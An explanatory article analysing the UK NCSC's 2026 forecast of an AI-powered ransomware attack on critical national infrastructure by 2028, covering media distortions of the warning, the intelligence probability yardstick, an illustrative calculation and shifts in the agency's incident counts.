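# The UK National Cyber Security Centre's warning of an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure by 2028

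## The NCSC and what it warned of on 3 November 2026

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the UK's technical authority on cyber security and part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. On 3 November 2026 its chief executive, Richard Horne, launched its Annual Review, which forecasts that attackers are highly likely to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028. In the launch speech Horne added that the UK faces a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents within months. News organisations in several countries reported the warning the same day, often in broader terms than the Review's, and the title of the NCSC's press release was also broader.

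### An adviser without powers of enforcement

The government set up the NCSC in 2016. Its mission, as Horne put it in *NCSC CEO's speech to mark the launch of the NCSC Annual Review* (2024), is to make the UK the safest place to live and work online. Its staff publish guidance for everyone from households to power companies, alert organisations to signs of an intruder on their networks, and work with the victims of serious attacks.

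The NCSC also writes threat assessments to inform policy. Its *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), which looks ahead to 2028, comes from a team that combines classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. Outsiders cannot see the classified intelligence, so they cannot fully check how the NCSC arrives at a forecast and can only compare it with public evidence.

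The NCSC is not a regulator and relies mainly on persuasion, which helps to explain why its chief executive addresses company boards so bluntly and publicly. It cannot order a water company to replace an old server, fine a hospital for ignoring its guidance or ban an insecure product. Ministers and regulators such as Ofgem, which oversees gas and electricity, hold such powers where they exist. The police and the National Crime Agency pursue the criminals.

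The Annual Review is the NCSC's yearly public account of its work and of the threat. The 2026 edition, *The State of the Cyber Nation* (NCSC, 2026), covers the NCSC's tenth year, from 1 September 2025 to 31 August 2026. It opens with forewords by Horne and a minister and a message from the director of GCHQ, and its chapters on the threat include one on AI. In *Joseph Jarnecki responds to the National Cyber Security Centre's annual review*, a comment for the defence think tank RUSI, Jarnecki (2025) called the previous edition a "snapshot" and argued that a Review is no place to announce government policy. Unlike the Review's account of past incidents, the AI forecast is a judgement about the future.

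### The vocabulary of the warning

Critical national infrastructure (CNI) means the facilities, systems and networks whose loss would severely disrupt essential services or endanger national security. The government has long counted thirteen sectors: chemicals, civil nuclear, communications, defence, emergency services, energy, finance, food, government, health, space, transport and water. In September 2024 ministers gave data centres the same status. Only the parts of a sector that the country could not do without count as critical, so a corner shop is part of the food sector but is not CNI.

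Malware is any malicious software. Ransomware is malware that locks or steals data so that the attacker can demand payment. For example, hospital staff might find their patient records scrambled and a note on the screen demanding payment by a deadline.

Attackers often plant ransomware by getting in through a vulnerability, a flaw in software or equipment that they can use. In late October 2026, governments and companies rushed to deal with two critical flaws that AI had helped find in a programming language vital to 70% of the world's websites. According to the Associated Press story in ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026), the flaws could in theory let an intruder control a web server without a password. An exploit is the code or method that turns a vulnerability into access or damage. For flaws like these, it might be a short program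 that sends the server a request it mishandles.

A patch is a software maker's fix for a flaw, such as an update that a phone installs overnight. It protects only the people who install it, and its release can show attackers where the flaw was.

Some systems no longer get patches. Legacy technology is equipment or software that is still in use although it is outdated, hard to update or no longer supported by its maker, such as a hospital scanner that runs on Windows 7. Technical debt is the backlog of weaknesses that builds up when an organisation puts off upkeep to save money. For example, a council adds to its technical debt each year that it adopts another workaround for its payments system instead of replacing it.

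Operational technology (OT) is the computers that control physical equipment. ABC News reported that Horne's examples include electricity switching, sluice gates at water facilities and refrigeration controls, and that he pointed to recent cyberattacks on refrigeration systems in French supermarkets. Owners expect such equipment to last for decades, so much of it is legacy technology.

### What the forecast covers

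According to Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, the Review's central judgement is that attackers are highly likely to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, and a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), give the judgement in nearly the same words.

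The judgement covers only one kind of attack, usually carried out for money, on one class of target. "Highly likely" has a set range of probability in UK intelligence work, which stops short of certainty. "By 2028" is less precise. It could mean before the start of 2028, fourteen months after the launch, or before the end of that year, nearly twenty-six months after it.

The vaguest term is "AI-powered malware". It can mean malicious software written with the help of an AI model, or software that calls on a model while it runs, for instance to decide which files to steal. Martin and The Straits Times both repeat the term without defining it, although the first meaning is much easier to satisfy. Programmers of every kind now use AI to write code, so ransomware gangs probably do too, but finished code seldom reveals who or what wrote it. Malware that consults a model during an attack is a stricter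 test, and investigators have a better chance of detecting it.

The forecast also does not specify any level of damage. If a gang encrypted a water company's billing records, that might count as a ransomware attack on CNI even if the water supply was unaffected.

Horne said in the speech that the months ahead hold a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. Unlike the 2028 warning, this claim covers incidents of every kind, against any victim, and concerns a period well before 2028. "Real prospect" is not a term on the intelligence analysts' scale, so nobody can attach a probability to it. Martin reported that officials pointed to the surge in flaws that software makers were uncovering, but that experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation, so Horne was predicting future attacks from the number of flaws.

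*Richard Horne's speech at the NCSC Annual Review 2026 launch* (Horne, 2026) begins with a woman running for a Tube train, whose life takes one of two courses depending on whether she catches it. Horne uses the speech to urge organisations to act while they have the choice, and he would presumably be glad if the prediction proved wrong.

### Old flaws at a new scale

Horne said the expected rise would come "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers can now find and exploit, on a vast scale, vulnerabilities that organisations have tolerated for far too long.

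The warning is based on AI reducing the time and skill that each attack takes. Finding a weak spot in a network and writing an exploit for it used to take a skilled person hours or weeks, and skilled attackers are few. A firm with an unpatched server could stay safe for years because nobody had tried to attack it. IT Pro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026) quotes the Review as saying that attacks become "easier, faster, and cheaper to execute". Attackers can then try many more targets, so the firm is more likely to be attacked.

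The Review's chapter on AI, NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), also says that attackers' goals are unlikely to change, while the speed and scale of their work are highly likely to grow. ABC News reported a further judgement that attackers are more likely to use AI to enhance and scale existing techniques than to find new vulnerabilities.

That judgement is slightly at odds with Horne's own evidence. He noted that major technology providers now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. He credited AI with the pace. Many of those flaws were presumably unknown before.

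The two positions are consistent if one distinguishes new kinds of attack from new examples of old kinds. When AI finds a mistake in twenty-year-old code, the flaw is new to defenders, but the type of mistake is usually familiar. Attackers often don't need newly discovered flaws either. According to Martin's account of the Review, even state-linked hackers often got in through internet-facing applications and flaws that victims had not patched in time.

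One exception to Horne's claim that AI adds nothing new comes from the NCSC itself. Woollacott (2026), in *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, reports the agency's view that using AI within CNI has enlarged the attack surface, meaning all the points at which an intruder could try to get in. The NCSC had already made this point in a May 2025 assessment. For example, when a company installs a chatbot with access to its records, it creates a new opening for intruders.

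In December 2026, after the launch, Haigh (2026) argued in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, a post on the NCSC's blog, that the progress of the most advanced models changes the calculation of risk for every organisation. The post places more emphasis on AI than Horne did, although a step change in capability is compatible with old methods of attack.

Horne called the underlying failure "tech on the cheap" and said that "we have collectively got away with" it for decades. Martin explains that Horne meant organisations that keep running systems past the end of their supported life and delay upgrades for reasons of "cost efficiency". Postponing an upgrade saved money and seldom had bad consequences, so a finance director who did it could look prudent. If AI makes those consequences more likely, the same decision becomes a bad one, even though the old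 system hasn't changed. Horne told executives that those who fail to act will have to explain themselves to investors, staff and customers when food is missing from the shelves and the lights are off.

The NCSC says in the Review that AI is exposing "years of technical debt" and a failure to adopt even basic protections. If that is right, ordinary maintenance would blunt many AI-enabled attacks as well as conventional ones. That conclusion suits an agency that has urged such maintenance for ten years, which is a good reason to look for independent evidence.

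### How one forecast became a general prediction

The NCSC itself first broadened the warning. The full title of its press release, *Cyber chief* (2026), is "Cyber chief: UK facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years". The title drops the words "ransomware" and "highly likely", refers to several attacks instead of one, and changes "by 2028" to "within two years", a period that ends in November 2028.

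News organisations made changes of their own. The Straits Times ran the Reuters story under a headline that the UK "must expect" an attack, although the text gives the ransomware judgement accurately. ABC News presented AI cyberattacks on the UK as certain in its headline but only "likely" in its first sentence. The same story lists AI-powered malware for ransomware among the things the attacks "could include", which makes the NCSC's actual forecast one example of a wider one. Euronews' *UK likely to face AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028* (2026) kept "likely" in the headline but left out ransomware. Woollacott wrote that UK infrastructure is likely to "fall victim to repeated AI-powered cyber attacks", probably from Russia, China and other hostile states. Constantin's headline, which specifies AI-powered ransomware, stayed closest to the Review.

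| Version | Event | Strength | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Review | A ransomware attack on CNI with AI-powered malware | "Highly likely" | By 2028 |
| Horne's speech | An unprecedented rise in cyber incidents of all kinds | "Real prospect" | Coming months |
| NCSC press release, title | AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure | "Facing" | Within two years |
| The Straits Times, headline | An AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure | "Must expect" | Within two years |
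| ABC News, headline | AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | "Will face" | By 2028 |
| Euronews, headline | AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | "Likely" | By 2028 |
| Woollacott, text | Repeated AI-powered attacks, probably by hostile states | "Likely" | Next two years |

A headline can omit "ransomware" and still be true. Every ransomware attack with AI-powered malware is also an AI-powered attack, so an AI-powered attack of any kind must be at least as probable as one of that type. By that reasoning, Euronews' "likely" is, if anything, too weak. The NCSC's earlier work also gives some support to the wider prediction. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, on a lecture Horne gave in June 2026, reports the assessment that by 2028 attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in legacy technology at scale across CNI.

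The other changes are harder to defend. The NCSC left open the possibility that no such attack will come, but "will face" and "must expect" rule it out. The plural "attacks" implies a frequency that is not in the ransomware forecast, and Woollacott's "repeated" implies it more strongly. "Fall victim" implies that the attacks succeed.

Naming hostile states as the probable attackers also merges two judgements. The NCSC expects China, Russia and others to use AI routinely in cyber operations by 2028, but ransomware is mainly a criminal business. A criminal gang could fulfil the Review's forecast by extorting money from a single infrastructure operator with malware that AI helped to write, though somebody who saw only the headlines might well picture a foreign power using AI to switch off the electricity grid.

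## The intelligence judgement and what "highly likely" means

In UK intelligence writing, "highly likely" means a probability of roughly 80% to 90%. The NCSC's analysts therefore allowed a roughly 10% to 20% chance that their ransomware forecast would not come true by 2028. Such figures are usually considered opinion rather than the output of a formula, and the government has rules for how analysts form and express them.

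### How analysts make an assessment

An intelligence assessment is a written answer to a question from someone who has to make a decision, such as a minister who wants to know whether ransomware gangs will adopt AI. The UK government's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment* describes the skills involved. Analysts find out what the reader needs to decide, gather intelligence and other information, and judge how good each source is. They record their sources so that an auditor could retrace the work, then analyse the material and write the assessment.

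The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) sets the standards for this work. The post is part of the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which says the post dates from 2005 and its holder heads a profession of more than 1,700 analysts across government. The NCSC's assessment team works within this system.

*Common Analytical Standards* (PHIA, 2025) tells analysts to resist any pressure to fit their findings to a policy. They should separate what they know from what they assume, weigh rival hypotheses and keep a fully referenced copy that includes the evidence against their judgement. They should also explain how a new judgement differs from earlier published ones. Each judgement should be falsifiable, meaning that events could prove it wrong, and should contain a hypothesis, a probability in words and a timeframe. The November forecast has all three, although the NCSC did not define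 some of the terms in its hypothesis.

### The probability yardstick

Defence Intelligence, part of the Ministry of Defence, developed a common scale for such words in the early 2000s, according to a UK government news story. Analysts across government now use an updated form, the probability yardstick. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives its seven ranges:

| Term | Approximate probability |
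|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

Some of the terms are narrower than in ordinary speech. On the yardstick, a "realistic possibility" has a probability slightly below 50%, while in ordinary speech it could mean anything that might plausibly happen. The ranges also have gaps between them, so an analyst who estimates a probability of 92% has to choose between "highly likely" and "almost certain". This presumably discourages arguments over a percentage point or two.

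PHIA prefers words because most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% would look more exact than it is. Readers can still use the ranges to score an agency over many forecasts. If its analysts use the yardstick well, eight or nine of every ten events they call highly likely should happen. If 2028 ended without an AI-powered ransomware attack on CNI, that alone would not show whether the NCSC had misjudged the threat or whether this was one of the one or two in ten that should not happen.

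Analysts also rate their confidence separately, as high, moderate or low. The rating depends on the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. If one analyst has read a gang's private messages about its new AI tool and another has only extrapolated from general trends, both might call an attack highly likely. But the second should report lower confidence, because one new fact could overturn the judgement. The NCSC's public AI assessments of 2024 and 2025 give no confidence ratings, which is a serious omission for a technology that changes this quickly.

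### Four sets of forecasts in three years

| Published | Period | Judgement | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | To 2025 | AI increases the volume and impact of cyberattacks | Almost certain |
| January 2024 | To 2025 | Criminals' use of AI to gain access adds to the global ransomware threat | Likely |
| January 2024 | Before 2025 | Attackers achieve more advanced uses of AI | Unlikely |
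| May 2025 | To 2027 | AI makes attackers better at exploiting known flaws | Almost certain |
| May 2025 | To 2027 | Faster exploitation adds to the threat to CNI or its suppliers | Highly likely |
| May 2025 | To 2027 | Developers produce fully automated, advanced attacks | Unlikely |
| June 2026 | By 2028 | Attackers use AI against known flaws in legacy CNI technology | Highly likely |
| November 2026 | By 2028 | Attackers use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on CNI | Highly likely |
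| November 2026 | By 2028 | China, Russia and other states routinely use AI in cyber operations | Highly likely |

In January 2024, NCSC analysts expected AI to help attackers mainly with deception. Their report, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, rates the expected gain for three groups of attackers at each stage of an attack. Novices stood to gain most, in phishing and other ways of tricking people, because AI could write convincing emails without the usual spelling mistakes. Organised crime groups would gain in phishing too, but only minimally in malware and exploits. The analysts thought AI could produce malware able to evade security filters only if somebody trained it on good exploit data. They saw a realistic possibility that highly capable states had enough such data. These judgements assumed no major breakthrough in AI during the period assessed.

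By May 2025 the emphasis had moved from deceiving people to attacking software. NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judged it highly likely that the most significant development would be AI that helps attackers find flaws and write exploits. The time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use in an attack had already shrunk to days, and AI would almost certainly shorten it further. The report expected skilled people to stay involved in advanced attacks, but added that "technical surprise is likely". The minister Pat McFadden told the NCSC's annual conference that the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment", as Tech Monitor reported, but this made public only the conclusions, not the evidence behind them.

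Horne announced the next judgement in a lecture at RUSI on 17 June 2026. ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks* quotes him as saying it is "highly likely" that attackers will use AI against known vulnerabilities in legacy CNI technology by 2028. RUSI wrote "likely" in its summary, which would mean a lower probability of between 55% and 75%, but Horne's quoted words are the better guide to what the analysts concluded.

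The main change over the three years is in what the NCSC predicts. The early judgements mostly concern trends and capabilities, such as more effective attacks, more skilled attackers and a growing threat. Five of the six key judgements of May 2025 include the words "almost certainly", which is easier to justify when the claim is that AI will make parts of an intrusion more efficient. In 2026 the NCSC began to predict events, which either happen or do not, so "highly likely" in November 2026 is a bolder statement than "almost certainly" was in much of the earlier work. The move from "likely" in 2024 to "highly likely" in 2026 does not mean that the NCSC raised its estimate for ransomware, because the two judgements describe different things.

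The NCSC titled the press release for its 2024 assessment *Global ransomware threat expected to rise with AI*. That title is firmer than the underlying judgement, which was that criminals' use of AI would likely contribute to the threat.

### How the earlier forecasts have fared

The 2024 assessment is the only one whose forecast period has ended. Its central prediction, a rise in the volume and impact of attacks, fits the figures for most of that period. Jarnecki noted that "highly significant" incidents rose by 50% in the NCSC's 2025 Review. According to POST, Parliament's science and technology office, the NCSC counted 204 nationally significant incidents in that Review, meaning those in the top three categories of its severity scale. The equivalent figure in the 2026 Review was 80, as Constantin reported, but most of the year it covers fell after the forecast period ended.

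These counts are weak evidence of AI's effect on attacks. The analysts wrote in 2024 that a rise in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers had harnessed AI. This is a poor test because incidents can also rise when more gangs form, a war begins or victims become more willing to report them. By the same logic, the drop to 80 would suggest that AI had stopped helping attackers, which the NCSC plainly does not believe.

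The prediction that attackers would improve old methods instead of inventing new ones has been more accurate. Constantin reports that most successful attacks in the year to August 2026 still relied on known flaws, stolen credentials and deception. The judgement that advanced uses of AI would remain with a few well-resourced attackers is harder to assess, because the most skilled attackers are also the best at hiding how they work.

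The May 2025 forecasts have up to a year left, and the early signs are mixed. The analysts said AI would almost certainly lead to more attacks on unpatched systems, but Martin reported in November 2026 that experts had yet to see a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly found flaws. The judgement that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely before the end of 2027 may have been too cautious. The "major step change" that Haigh described in December 2026 is the kind of surprise the analysts warned might upset their forecasts.

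The June 2026 judgement may already be close to coming true, and one confirmed British case would be enough to fulfil it. According to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes (the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) say AI has helped attackers find weaknesses and develop exploits, especially against critical systems built on legacy technology.

Under PHIA's standards, analysts should explain how new judgements relate to old ones, but the May 2025 assessment says only that it "builds on" its predecessor and does not review how accurate those forecasts had been so far. A short table of past judgements and outcomes would take the NCSC little effort and give outsiders a much better reason to believe the next judgement.

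### What would make the ransomware forecast true

As worded, the forecast requires attackers to use the malware but not to succeed. On the loosest reading, it would cover an infected email that a hospital's filter blocked. Horne spoke in June of attackers using AI "against" known flaws, which includes failed attempts. The Record's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure* (2026) instead reported the judgement as a forecast that attackers would use AI to "exploit" those flaws, which implies that they get in.

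Blocked attacks are also hard to classify. Horne said in the same lecture that the NCSC regularly stops breaches "before their intent becomes clear". If defenders remove an intruder on the first day, they may never learn whether they caught a spy or an extortionist. A reasonable minimum would require that the malware ran on an operator's systems and that the attackers locked or stole data, or tried to, so they could demand payment.

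The November judgement, as Constantin and Martin report it, mentions only CNI, so an attack on a supplier should not count unless the supplier is itself part of CNI. In May 2025 the analysts wrote of a threat to "CNI or CNI supply chains", which suggests that they treat the two as distinct. The distinction matters because many ransomware victims are suppliers. If a gang locked the computers of a firm that runs payroll for several water companies, the water companies would suffer although nobody had attacked them directly.

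If **AI-powered malware** has the broad meaning of malware written with AI's help, most of the forecast had come true before the NCSC made it. The analysts said in May 2025 that attackers were almost certainly already using AI for "basic malware generation". The only part left was for a gang to use such malware against an infrastructure operator. On the narrow meaning, the malware would also have to call on an AI model while it ran.

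An attack could rely heavily on AI and still fall outside both meanings. A gang might use AI to choose its victim, write the phishing email and find a way through the network, then lock the files with ordinary ransomware that it bought years ago. By the wording, this would not count because the malware was not AI-powered, though an official who wanted to show that the warning had been right would be tempted to count it. Such attacks may well be common, since the 2024 assessment predicted that organised gangs would gain more from AI in phishing and reconnaissance than in malware.

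The NCSC's past usage suggests that "by 2028" includes 2028. Its January 2024 assessment looked ahead "two years" and also described its period as "to 2025", so that period ran to about the end of 2025. By the same convention, the current forecast runs to the end of 2028. The NCSC's press release supports this reading, since its two-year period ends less than two months earlier. EconoTimes' *UK Cyber Agency Warns AI Malware Could Target Critical Infrastructure* (2026) gives the deadline as "before 2028", which would shorten the period by a year and has less support.

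The NCSC has not named anyone to decide whether an attack involved AI. If the malware calls on a model, investigators may find stored prompts, an access key for an AI service or a record of its traffic with that service. If AI only helped to write the code, they may need an arrested programmer's computer or records from the AI company whose product the programmer used. The people with the best evidence also have reasons to keep quiet. Victims worry about their reputations, and The Record notes that British intelligence has been more guarded than Washington about publicly identifying intrusions into infrastructure. The forecast could therefore come true without the public finding out.

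### An illustration with assumed numbers

A simple calculation shows how little has to happen for a forecast of this form to come true. The inputs below are illustrative assumptions, not the NCSC's figures, and nothing suggests that its analysts worked this way.

Suppose that gangs carry out n ransomware attacks on UK CNI during the period, and that each has the same independent chance q of involving AI-powered malware. The chance that a given attack does not involve it is 1−q, and the chance that none of them does is (1−q)^n. The chance of at least one is therefore

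1 − (1−q)^n.

This equals 85%, the middle of the "highly likely" range, when (1−q)^n = 0.15, so q = 1 − 0.15^(1/n). The table gives q for three values of n, at 85% and at both ends of the range.

| Ransomware attacks on CNI (n) | q needed for 80% | q needed for 85% | q needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.9% | 17.3% | 20.6% |
| 20 | 7.7% | 9.0% | 10.9% |
| 40 | 3.9% | 4.6% | 5.6% |

With 40 attacks, fewer than one in twenty would need to involve AI-powered malware. With ten, about one in six would. In the 85% column, the expected number of such attacks is below two in every row, so the forecast could come true even if nearly all ransomware remained conventional. A single minor attack could fulfil the forecast, so its high probability doesn't indicate how much damage to expect.

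Public figures give only a rough idea of n. According to The Record, the NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting CNI and its "supporting ecosystem" in the year to May 2026 and linked about 75% of them to states. That leaves around 50 a year not linked to states, some of which hit suppliers and some of which weren't ransomware. Forty attacks on CNI itself in about two years is conceivable but may be too high.

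The calculation also depends heavily on what "AI-powered" means. If the term included any ransomware that AI helped to write, and that were half of all ransomware, ten attacks would give a 99.9% probability that at least one was AI-powered, and the right term would be "almost certain". The NCSC's choice of "highly likely" suggests that its analysts used a stricter meaning or expected very few attacks.

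The weakest assumption is that the attacks are independent. Gangs buy tools from the same sellers and copy one another, so AI-powered malware might spread to many of them or to none. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it catches on and is used in 20% of attacks, and a 50% chance that it is never used. The average chance that an attack involves it is then 10%. If 40 attacks each had an independent 10% chance of involving it, the chance of at least one would be 98.5%. Under the all-or-nothing assumption, the chance is only about 50%, because half the time the malware is never used. An analyst who says 85% therefore has to be fairly sure that gangs will adopt the technology at all.

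Public confirmation is less likely if investigators miss some uses of AI. In the example with 40 attacks and a q of 4.6%, if investigators recognised AI in only half of the cases where gangs used it, the chance of at least one recognised case would fall from 85% to about 61%.

### Reasons for doubt and for trust

The NCSC's reasoning is hard to check, and secrecy is only part of the reason. Its public assessments of 2024 and 2025 do not link individual judgements to specific evidence, even where the sources are open. They also do not include a model that would let readers change an assumption and see how the probability changes. PHIA requires analysts to keep a fully referenced version of their work, but that version is for auditors, not the public.

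The NCSC also has a motive to warn of attacks, because it exists to persuade organisations to defend themselves. A warning of an attack that never comes would lead some companies to replace old servers that they should have replaced anyway, whereas Parliament would demand an explanation if the NCSC stayed silent and a gang shut down a hospital. PHIA's rule on independence protects analysts from being told what to conclude, but it cannot remove that imbalance. The NCSC's leaders also decide which judgements to put in a press release, and they are most likely to choose the most frightening ones.

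However, the NCSC has information that private researchers do not. Its staff help victims who never speak publicly, and GCHQ intercepts communications abroad. Evidence that a particular gang was testing an AI tool would justify a much higher probability than public reports could, and the NCSC could not reveal it without warning the gang.

The analysts have also shown restraint. In 2024 they expected organised criminals to gain little from AI in writing malware, and in 2025 they called fully automated advanced attacks unlikely. If those judgements are wrong, the NCSC will have understated the threat, which an agency trying to scare people would be unlikely to do. The yardstick adds some discipline too, since analysts who write "highly likely" commit to a probability range and openly accept that the prediction may fail.

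How much a reader has to rely on that record depends on what the forecast means. Readers can judge for themselves that the broad version is plausible, because it requires only a modest number of ransomware attacks and some use of AI by the programmers behind them. The narrower version requires malware that queries a model during an attack on a British infrastructure operator, and giving that a probability of 80% to 90% depends much more heavily on evidence that only the NCSC and its partners have seen.

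## The NCSC's incident records in its tenth year

The NCSC counted 80 nationally significant incidents between 1 September 2025 and 31 August 2026, down from 204 the year before. There is no known explanation for the fall. It looks odd beside the warning of worse to come, conflicts with Horne's public statements during the year, and came as organisations reported slightly more attacks to the NCSC than before. So the records are more useful for learning how attackers get in than for judging whether the threat is growing, and they don't include a count of attacks that involved AI.

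### How a report becomes an incident

Most cases begin when a victim contacts the NCSC. According to its guidance, the agency gives priority to networks of national significance but welcomes reports "for information" on any incident, because they help it understand the threat. A company that has already removed an intruder can report the attack even if it doesn't want help.

The agency's Incident Management team then triages the reports. According to the NCSC's *Categorising UK cyber incidents* (2023), the team assesses each incident's severity and potential impact on the UK, places it in one of six categories and directs resources to the most serious. Only the NCSC and law enforcement bodies such as the National Crime Agency may assign a category. Because victims have no say in the category, the Scottish Government's *Public sector cyber incident co-ordination procedure* gives public bodies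 the six category names but omits the full descriptions.

| Category | What it requires | Who leads the response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. National cyber emergency | Sustained disruption of essential services or harm to national security, with severe economic or social consequences or loss of life | Ministers, with the NCSC coordinating the technical work |
| 2. Highly significant | Serious impact on central government, essential services, a large share of the population or the economy | NCSC |
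| 3. Significant | Serious impact on a large organisation or on wider or local government, or considerable risk to central government or essential services | NCSC |
| 4. Substantial | Serious impact on a medium-sized organisation, or considerable risk to a large one or to wider or local government | NCSC or law enforcement |
| 5. Moderate | An attack on a small organisation, considerable risk to a medium-sized one, or early signs of activity against a large one or the government | Regional or local police |
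| 6. Localised | An attack on an individual, or early signs of activity against a small or medium-sized organisation | Local police |

"Nationally significant" incidents are those in Categories 1 to 3, and "highly significant" incidents are those in Category 2. An incident can be nationally significant before it does any damage, because a considerable risk to essential services is enough for Category 3. It can also qualify without affecting infrastructure, for example when ransomware stops a large clothing retailer from trading.

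The written definition of Category 2 is stricter because it requires a serious impact, not just a risk of one. But National Technology News' *‘Highly significant’ cyber-attacks rise by almost 50%, warns NCSC* described the highly significant incidents of 2025 as those with "the potential" for a serious impact on essential services. If the triage team uses that looser test, more incidents will qualify than under the written definition.

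The incident scale measures harm and the importance of the victim, not the attacker's skill or tools. If a foreign intelligence service broke into a power company and defenders caught it within hours, the case might rank as low as Category 5, as an early sign of activity against a large organisation. A crude ransomware attack that closed a hospital's operating theatres would rank far higher. The attack that the NCSC forecasts for 2028 could fall almost anywhere on the scale, so the annual totals would not show whether it had happened.

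### The figures for 2026 and earlier years

Constantin writes that the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in its tenth year, of which 337 needed its support. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK: NCSC Reports 130% Spike in "Nationally Significant" Cyber Incidents* (2025) gives the figures for the previous year and some for 2024. The table adds the available figures for earlier years, with dashes where figures are missing.

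| Year to 31 August | Reports | Incidents needing support | Nationally significant | Highly significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | – | – | 1 |
| 2023 | – | – | – | 4 |
| 2024 | – | 430 | 89 | 12 |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 | 18 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 | – |

Some of the older figures come from weak sources. Briefly's *NCSC demands action amid 50% surge in major UK cyberattacks*, a news digest, reports that the 2025 total was one lower than the year before, which gives 430 for 2024. The counts of highly significant incidents for 2022 and 2023 come from Advania's *NCSC annual review 2025*, a post on an IT company's forum.

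Going further back would not help much, because counts from the NCSC's first two years are not comparable with later ones. The agency adopted its present scale in 2018, when it replaced three categories with six, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC: New Categorization Framework Will Improve Cyber-Response* (2018).

The 2025 figures made headlines because nationally significant incidents, those in the top three categories, had more than doubled to the highest number on record. They rose by 115 while less serious incidents fell by 116, from 341 to 225, so the NCSC supported one fewer incident in total than in 2024. The shift could mean that attackers were doing more harm or that the triage team had begun to grade similar cases more severely, since either would produce the same totals.

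In 2026 the shift reversed. Incidents in the top three categories fell by 124, while less serious incidents rose by only 32, so the total fell by 92. Reports rose by 6%, and the share of reported cases that the NCSC supported fell from about 25% in 2025 to about 18% in 2026.

### The fall from 204 to 80

The count of 80 averages about three incidents every two weeks. In April 2026, nearly eight months into the same reporting year, Horne told the agency's CYBERUK conference in Glasgow that his teams were handling four nationally significant incidents every week. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reports Horne saying that the rate had held fairly steady since he first gave the figure in October 2025.

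These statements cannot both be right if they use the same count. Thirty weeks passed between 1 September and the end of March. At four a week, the NCSC would have recorded about 120 nationally significant incidents in that time, 50% more than the 80 the Review gives for the full year. Rounding does not explain the difference, because even three a week would have produced about 90. For the year to end on 80, the rate until April must have been below 2.7 a week, even if there were no such incidents in the remaining five months.

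Horne may have been repeating an old average. The "four a week" figure began with the previous year's 204 incidents, which come to 3.9 a week, and a speaker can easily keep using a memorable number after it is out of date. However, he also told the conference that most of the nationally significant incidents his teams were handling now came directly or indirectly from foreign states. That was a new claim about current cases, so someone had presumably reviewed them.

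Another possibility is that the NCSC regrades incidents as it learns more. An intruder in a ministry's network looks like a considerable risk to central government on the first day. If investigators find a week later that the intruder reached only a test server, the case might drop to Category 4 or lower. Horne could have used provisional grades and the Review final ones. This would explain the difference between April and November, but not the fall since 2025, unless that year's Review used provisional grades.

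The agency may also have changed its rules, although the 2023 text of the scale appears to be current. A stricter reading of Category 3 would move cases into Category 4 but leave the total needing support unchanged, and that total fell by more than a fifth. A change in what counts as one incident would explain the figures better, because grouping related cases would reduce both the nationally significant count and the total. If attackers use a single flaw to break into forty organisations, the NCSC could record forty incidents or one, and the published scale does not specify which. Nothing confirms that the NCSC began grouping cases this way.

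Finally, serious attacks may have become rarer. The 2026 figure of 80 is close to the 89 of 2024, so 2025 might have been an unusually bad year. The number of highly significant incidents in 2026 would help to show whether this is right, because an attack that has seriously disrupted an essential service is hard to classify as less serious. Without that number, the fall is not evidence that the country has become safer, nor is it evidence for the NCSC's warning. The NCSC gave the 2025 rise such prominence that it ought to explain the larger change the following year.

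The low figure also affects how to read Horne's prediction of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. If the next Review counted 200 nationally significant incidents, the increase of 120 would be larger than the one in 2025, but the total would still be below 2025's. To check his prediction, readers would first need to decide whether it concerns reports, incidents needing support or only the most serious ones, and whether it means a record increase or a record level.

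### Incidents affecting critical infrastructure

The annual totals cover victims of every kind. The best public figure for infrastructure is still the one Horne gave in his June lecture: more than 200 incidents affecting CNI and its "supporting ecosystem" in the year to May 2026, about 75% of them linked to states. RUSI and Telecompaper's *NCSC warns hostile states are increasing attacks on critical infrastructure* both give that period for the figure.

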